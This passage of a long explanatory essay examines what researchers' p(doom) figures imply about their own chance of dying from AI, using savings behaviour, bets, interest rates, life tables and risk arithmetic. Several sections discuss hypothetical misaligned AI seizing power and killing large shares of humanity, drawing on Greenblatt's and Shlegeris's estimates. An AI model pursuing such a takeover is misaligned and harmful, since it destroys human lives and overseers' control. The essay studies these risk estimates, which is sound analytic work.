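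He told people to go on saving, because money would be useful in many possible futures and they could take it out of an American retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. He advised against large debts, apart from a mortgage, since lenders would still want their money if the world survived. He thought people should still have children. Living only for pleasure might work for a few months, he wrote, but would then start to feel empty. Even people who thought doom likely within a decade would live long enough to regret reckless choices.

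Mowshowitz compared the situation to the Cold War. He said employees of the RAND Corporation, which did nuclear planning for the US government, had "famously" not paid into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thought this might not have been so crazy, given how close the world came to nuclear war. He cited no source, and a reader who searched for one found nothing.

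*AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay on AI and interest rates by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, provides better evidence. It reviews research on how people save when they expect to die. A few papers found that during the Cold War, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

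Expecting an early death can change what people do, but it doesn't always change their finances much. One LessWrong writer who summarised research on people with fatal diagnoses concluded that they go on spending much as before, apart from medical costs and moderate changes in giving and investment. If people whose doctors have told them they are dying keep to their usual habits, a researcher who fears a disputed and unprecedented event might do the same.

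### Whether saving reveals belief

The psychologist Paul Bloom once heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that his views had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have similarly challenged others who predict doom.

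The challenge is fair to someone who claims 99%, but it weakens quickly at lower probabilities. A person who sees a 30% chance of doom has a 70% chance of needing a pension, so they have good reason to save. In November 2026 a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had stopped saving (Annapurna, 2026, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*). Neither of the two people who replied had. One wrote that even somebody who saw an 80% chance of being dead in two years should plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

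*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes, as a compromise, reducing saving in proportion to the chance that the world will no longer be normal. A person who would normally save £500 a month, but sees only a 60% chance that the world stays normal, would save £300. An observer couldn't tell from the smaller amount whether the other 40% was the chance of death or of enormous wealth.

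Many people have stopped saving because they expect AI to bring wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk has said saving for retirement will not matter because AI will create so much abundance. Career changes are just as ambiguous as a sign that someone expects to die from AI. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes a Center for AI Safety employee who left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so quickly. Fear for one's career is enough to explain that decision, since students could see what ChatGPT could already do with code, as Hendrycks told the programme.

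People also save for reasons that have little to do with their forecasts. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* said the most important was probably wanting "a sense of normalcy". Others worry that AI will take their jobs without killing them, which makes savings more valuable. Several readers of the London memoir said they still paid into their pensions. One pointed out that the tax advantages make American retirement accounts worthwhile for many people who may need the money early. Another suggested that people who work on preventing catastrophes could think of their pension as a performance bonus.

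The reporter Rob Price interviewed a young AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, whom he called Henry, for an article republished in Chinese as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). Henry saw about a 50% chance that within a few years AI would become powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival. He had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He was also planning to build a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000, with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years' supply of food.

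Henry probably believes what he says, since few people would go to such lengths otherwise. The shelter would be useless against the AI that Yudkowsky describes, which would hunt down any survivors, so Henry was preparing for a disaster that he and his family might live through. Given how much he thinks is at stake, his donations and work would make sense at a risk of 5% as well as 50%.

### Bets on the end of the world

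Both sides of a bet stand to lose money if they are wrong, which seems to make betting a cleaner test, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning. Caplan, the optimist, therefore paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, 13 years before the bet's 2030 deadline. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here then.

Even this bet tells us less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than one might think. Suppose that he could have earned 2% a year above inflation on safe investments. After 13 years, $100 would have grown to about $129. He would break even if the chance of extinction by 2030 were

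1 − 129 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

So the bet would have been good value for somebody who thought humanity would probably survive. Larger bets would be more informative, but the optimist would have to trust the pessimist to keep enough money to repay a debt that the pessimist never expects to fall due. If the pessimist spent the money and the world ended two years later than predicted, the debt would fall due first and ruin them.

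Other ways of betting require even more specific predictions. An investor could bet that AI companies' shares will fall, but the shares might rise for years before a catastrophe and make the bet worthless. Someone who expects a nuclear war would buy different things from someone who expects a slow loss of human control. A researcher who empties their savings account and buys a bunker may also find it harder to persuade governments to listen. Refusing to bet is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't mean what they say.

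### What interest rates might show

Chow and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole economy. If savers expected AI to kill everyone soon, they would have little reason to save. Lenders would have less money to offer, and interest rates would rise. The same would happen if they expected AI to make them very rich, because they would rather spend now, while they are still comparatively poor. A standard equation in economics expresses both effects:

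r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might die first, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is a risk of about 7% a year. If all savers shared Soares's view, ρ would rise by about 0.07 and interest rates by about seven percentage points.

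At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues' model gave 2.8% for a world without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, and 5.9% under a well-known forecast in which the chance of such AI rises gradually over 30 years. A 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. If the markets were wrong, people who recognized it could make a great deal of money by betting that rates would rise. Christiano had said publicly that he had made such a bet, against 30-year government bonds.

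But Christiano's bet doesn't show that he expected to die, because interest rates are almost useless for telling whether people fear AI or are hopeful about it. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. As with pensions, the effect depends on how soon people expect the world to change, and hardly at all on whether they expect to survive it.

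Critics doubt that anyone can infer even that much from the rates. One critic estimated that tens of millions of savers who expect the end would have to spend more before interest rates moved. He argued that professional investors won't correct the price, because a bet on rising rates pays off only if everyone else becomes convinced early enough for the winner to enjoy the money. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, added that nobody gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Chow and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if AI takes over too suddenly for markets to react. Another commenter, who knows many investors who expect powerful AI soon, said they seem to prefer AI companies' shares because those pay better if property still matters afterwards.

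Halperin was still making the argument in September 2025, when he said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* that real interest rates were not particularly high. The critic who doubted that investors would correct those rates compared them to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe, very few of whom work on AI safety.

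## How to tell a small chance of catastrophe from an expectation of death

If someone has stated some probabilities, a little arithmetic can often show whether they expect AI to kill them, which pension accounts and interest rates can't. Researchers usually estimate the chance of something happening to humanity, such as an AI takeover. The chance that it kills a particular person by a particular date is usually much lower.

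### From a takeover to a person's own death

A person's chance of dying from AI by a given date is roughly

A person's chance of dying because of AI by a given date equals the chance of an AI takeover by then times the chance of dying if it happens, plus the chance that AI causes their death in some other way.

The last part covers deaths without a takeover, such as those from a war between countries racing to build AI or from an epidemic of a pathogen that someone designed with AI's help.

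Buck Shlegeris's estimate of 35% for a takeover within ten years is a good one to work with, because he also said what he thinks would happen to people afterwards. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, whose guesses appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, Greenblatt would expect about half of the people now alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Combining the two men's figures gives

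0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, or 17.5%, for the death of a given person, and

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%, for extinction.

The risk to one person is twice the risk of extinction because a takeover could kill a great many people and leave others alive. Greenblatt's "half" is an average over very different futures. He gives a 25% chance that everyone dies, and in the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die:

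0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Both results are upper bounds for deaths from a takeover in this decade. Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if the last person dies within 300 years of it. He imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years, but a takeover in 2035 still might not kill people until 2038. He also counts some stranger fates as death, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent.

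Counting deaths that don't involve a takeover brings the total back up. Shlegeris sees takeover as the main reason to expect mass deaths in the next decade, so for him this addition is small. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of most humans dying without a takeover at 9%. Adding that figure as a rough allowance raises the total to 26.5%, about half the probability needed to expect death.

Greenblatt thinks so many people might survive mainly because sparing them would take an AI little time and few resources. An AI with all the power and no interest in humans would probably kill them as a by-product of covering the planet with industry. But he thinks keeping them alive would delay that expansion by less than a month, and would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even an AI that cared about people very slightly might accept that, and he puts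 the chance that it would care at least that much at about 85%. He then adds deaths from the takeover itself, since killing people may make it easier for the AI to win, and a small chance that the AI wants them dead.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and other people's guesses differ widely. One reader who shared many of his intuitions could not go above 10% or 15% for the chance that AI would care even a little. If around 85% of people would die after a takeover, Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would imply that any one person has about a 30% chance of being killed. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt's estimate, giving "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover involves billions of deaths.

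For Shlegeris himself, this dispute can't make the difference between expecting to live and expecting to die from a takeover. Even if it killed everyone at once, his risk from it would be 35%. It matters more for people who are surer that a takeover is coming. On Greenblatt's figures, somebody who was *certain* of a takeover within ten years would have only an even chance of dying from it. Somebody who put the takeover at 70% would have to believe that it kills more than 71% of people, since

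0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

A person who expects to die from a takeover within years has to think both that one will probably happen soon and that people rarely survive it. Soares believes both. Many researchers who are very worried about losing control to AI accept at most one.

### What a ten-year risk means per year

Somebody who survives ten years has survived each of the ten. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of survival multiplied by itself ten times must equal the ten-year chance. For a ten-year risk of 10%, the yearly risk is

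1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1%.

The table's last column gives the median survival time, which is how long it takes for a person's chance of having died to reach 50% if nothing else can kill them.

| Risk over ten years | Risk per year | Median survival from this cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 690 years |
| 10% | 1.05% | 66 years |
| 17.5% | 1.9% | 36 years |
| 35% | 4.2% | 16 years |
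| 50% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 90% | 20.6% | 3 years |

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade sounds like a forecast of doom, but at exactly 10% the median survival time is 66 years. An American aged 30 can expect to live about another 50 years. Over that time, a steady risk of 10% per decade would add up to

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

That is a horrifying number, and it still leaves old age and ordinary illness as the more likely end.

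Almost nobody in the field believes the risk is constant. Most would say it is low until someone builds AI capable of taking over, high for some years after that, and perhaps low again if humanity survives. A researcher might put nearly all of a 10% risk in the years 2033 to 2036 and almost none after 2040. That person would have about a 90% chance of never dying from AI, so they would have no median time until death from AI, and they could dread those few years while still planning for their seventies.

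### Next to the ordinary causes of death

Most people have a poor sense of how large a 10% or 17.5% chance of death is, so it helps to compare these figures with official statistics. According to Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, 98,027 of every 100,000 Americans would reach the age of 30 at current death rates, and 96,428 would reach 40. The chance that a 30-year-old dies within ten years is therefore

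1 − 96,428 ÷ 98,027 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

The risk of death from all causes other than AI is 2.2% for men and 1.1% for women. The 17.5% risk from AI, based on Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's figures, is nearly eleven times the average of those two rates.

In 2023 an American man aged 30 had a 0.21% chance of dying within a year, and a woman of the same age had a 0.09% chance, according to NCHS's *Life table for males* (2025) and the companion table for women. A 1.05% yearly risk from AI would be about five times the man's ordinary risk and twelve times the woman's.

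AI would be a 30-year-old's most likely cause of death in the next decade if the chance of dying from it exceeded that of the leading ordinary cause, even if it stayed below the 1.6% chance of dying from all ordinary causes combined. CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* ranks accidents first among people aged 25 to 34 and those aged 35 to 44. Accidents cause fewer than half of the deaths in either group, so a 30-year-old's chance of dying in one before 40 must be below about 0.8%. A 1% chance of dying from AI would exceed that, and the person would still have a 97% chance of reaching 40.

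If a young researcher says that AI is the thing most likely to kill them in the next ten years, we can infer only that they put the risk at around 1% or more. The same remark from an older person would imply a higher estimate, because their risk of dying from other causes is higher. Americans aged 65 have about a 17% chance of dying within ten years from all causes, close to the risk the 30-year-old in the example faces from AI, yet few of them assume they will be dead by 75. The ordinary risk of dying within ten years reaches 50% only in the late seventies, so a healthy 30-year-old who expects AI to kill them within a decade thinks their prospects are about as bad as a 78-year-old's.

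People can sound as if they expect AI to kill them without saying that they do. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58, writes of the prospect of surviving until 65 rather than dying in an "AI apocalypse" before then. Someone could write this whether they put that risk at 10% or 60%. Even without an AI catastrophe, an American man of 58 has about an 8% chance of dying before 65.

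### Why a small chance can justify alarm

The *expected loss* from a possible disaster is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. When the loss is all of humanity, even a low probability gives a huge expected loss. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were among the least worried people surveyed, but their median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 still means about 31 million expected deaths at today's population.

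Gowers arrived at his eight million lives for a tenth of a percentage point in the same way:

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

Eight million is the expected number of lives saved, not a count of particular people. The work would have one chance in a thousand of saving everyone and 999 of changing nothing, either because humanity would have survived anyway or because it dies in spite of the work. A mathematician could take up AI safety for this reason and still feel confident of living to old age.

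Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes the same calculation in money, starting from how much people already pay to avoid small risks of death. At those values, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the 1% risk from AI falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases Jones examines, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even without counting the benefit to future generations. On this view, a 1% risk justifies a very large effort even though a person who faces it will almost certainly survive.

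The least reliable estimate in these calculations is usually how much the work reduces the risk, rather than how large the risk is. Nobody knows how to tell whether a research institute has lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, by a thousandth of that or not at all. People who compare many speculative projects also tend to choose the ones whose benefits they overestimate most, a problem known as the optimiser's curse.

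### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Critics often say that multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses can justify anything. This kind of reasoning goes back to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* explains his argument that if there is any chance that God rewards believers with eternal happiness, believing is the best bet, because even an unlikely infinite reward outweighs any finite one.

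In 2007, Yudkowsky named a version of Pascal's wager without infinities *Pascal's mugging*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later told it as a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until he promises a quadrillion happy days many times over. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but he multiplies the tiny chance that he isn't by the huge reward and hands over the wallet. Pascal's reasoning has gone wrong, because anyone could rob him every day by promising a large enough reward.

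The usual reply is that a 10% chance of extinction is far higher than the chance that the mugger keeps his promise. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a writer describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within the next decade. They answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still important because of the stakes. People reason about 10% chances all the time. If your local library gives away ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, going to check isn't a Pascal's wager, even though the chance of success is only 14%.

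Those answers are among the few that give a chance of death within years, and some are 50% or higher. But the writer does not say how many people gave each answer or how they were chosen, so we can't tell from the conversations how common it is to expect death within years.

The writer does not expect AI to kill everyone and, when pressed, would put the chance at maybe 1%. Yet that chance was enough for the writer to want laws against deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified as aligned. People working on malaria vaccines or better batteries would laugh if asked whether their product might kill everyone. The writer thinks society should treat a technology very differently when its developers don't laugh at that question.

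In the only comment below the essay, a reader objects that this reply addresses the wrong argument. When critics compare AI safety to Pascal's wager, they often mean *longtermism*, the view that the welfare of the vast numbers of people who may live in the future should matter most in our choices today. The tiny probability in that argument is the chance that septillions of people will ever exist. A high risk of near-term extinction makes that chance even smaller, so arguing that the risk is 10% does not help the longtermist. The reader agrees that a 10% risk should worry people who have never heard of longtermism.

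That is right only as far as the risk really is of that order, and some people put it far lower. *AI might kill everyone* makes the small-chance claim on the basis of a credence in doom of "only a few percent". A commenter replied that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was more like one in ten million, starting from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. At that level, the expected loss among people now alive is

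8.2 billion ÷ 10 million = 820 deaths over ten years.

Many ordinary dangers kill more people than that, so the commenter could justify treating extinction as a top priority only by counting enormous numbers of future people. The comparison with the mugger is a serious objection to that reasoning. But how long other mammal species have lasted is weak evidence about a technology that no other mammal has built.

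### The same 10% and opposite conclusions

Small probabilities can justify alarm, and some people who see a 10% chance of catastrophe want AI development stopped, but others with the same estimate build AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the heads of leading AI companies have given figures of about 10% to 25% and continue their work. Fear of rivals is one reason, but there is also a serious argument that a 10% risk is worth taking even without a race.

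Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that argument on behalf of people who are alive today. All of them will die anyway if medicine stays roughly as it is, and about 170,000 people do so every day. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

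(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%. At a risk of 10%, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,260.

The result depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now, and on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, and finds that the best delay is often a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. He leaves the effects on people not yet born for later work. Counting them gives a much stronger reason to wait, since a delay would do them very little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from ever living.

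Jones (2025) is a set of slides on the same choice, in which AI brings much faster economic growth and a one-time chance of killing everyone. Whether to accept that risk depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's income is worth the same to the rich as to the poor. If γ is higher, it is worth less to the rich, who "do not need a 4th flat screen TV" and care more about staying alive to enjoy what they have.

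| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest risk of extinction worth taking | Build at a 10% risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: faster growth, γ = 1 | 33% | Yes |
| Jones: faster growth, γ = 2 or 3 | 2% or less | No |
| Jones: faster growth and half the death rate, γ = 3 | about 25% | Yes |
| Bostrom: 20 more years of life | 33% | Yes |
| Bostrom: about 1,400 years of life | 97% | Yes |

Medical progress matters so much because it could offset the risk of dying from AI by reducing the risk of dying from disease. A cautious person would not accept a 10% chance of dying in exchange for more money, but might accept it in exchange for a cure for cancer.

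Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion by imagining a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity. They find that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might refuse to build the AI at all unless the risk could be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if there is no limit to how much people can gain from extra wealth. Haggstrom finds Bostrom's case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One can also accept Bostrom's arithmetic but deny that a few companies have the right to take the gamble for everyone else.

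People who agree that the risk is 10% can disagree completely about what to do, because they value future people, longer lives and consent differently. The policies they support are therefore a poor guide to whether they expect to die. One writer who asked for a ban on unverified AI put the risk at about 1%, while some people building AI put it at 25%.

### Five questions for any quoted figure

The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate a p(doom). A reader needs to ask which event a quoted figure covers, who would die in it, by when, on what condition, and how the speaker arrived at the figure to know what it implies about the speaker's own death.

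How somebody obtained a number matters because two people can arrive at the same one with very different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives within the period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. A person who puts every step at 50% gets a p(doom) of about 19%. Another who is certain that such AI will arrive, but puts p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%, gets about 20%. If the AI arrives, the first person's estimate doubles to about 38% and the second's doesn't change. So although they started with almost the same p(doom), only the first will be much more frightened by rapid progress. Growiec and Prettner made up these numbers as illustrations,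 and know of no expert who has given all four.

The table puts the questions to four statements from the debate.

| Statement | Which event? | By when? | On what condition? | Who dies? | How obtained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% | Extinction | September 2036 | None stated | Everyone | Personal judgement |
| Summit attendees: median of 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None stated | Anything from nobody to everyone | Poll of 59 people |
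| Christiano: "50-50 chance of doom" | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | Most people, in less than half of the cases | Personal judgement |
| Gowers: a 30% chance is "not an extreme position" in some circles | Extinction | Within five years | None stated | Everyone | An impression of what other people believe |

Hubinger's figure needs no conversion, because it already covers his own death within ten years.

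The Summit median is much harder to use. If the 25% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, and half of it were a risk of death, the risk of dying in the next ten years would be about 2%. If all of it fell within those ten years and nobody survived, the risk would be 25%. Both figures are far too low to count as an expectation of death.

Christiano's figure shows how a number can lose its meaning as people repeat it. Growiec and Prettner say p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, then list Christiano at about 50%, a figure they took from a public list. A reader would naturally conclude that he sees about a 50% chance of everyone being dead by 2100. But his own breakdown gave a 20% chance of *most* people dying within ten years of powerful AI.

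The remark by Gowers comes closest to the belief that caused so much alarm in 2023. If the risk stayed the same for a second period of five years, a 30% chance of extinction within five years would become

1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51%, within ten.

Anyone who holds that view only just counts as expecting to die within years. But Gowers didn't name anyone who holds it or say how many people do.
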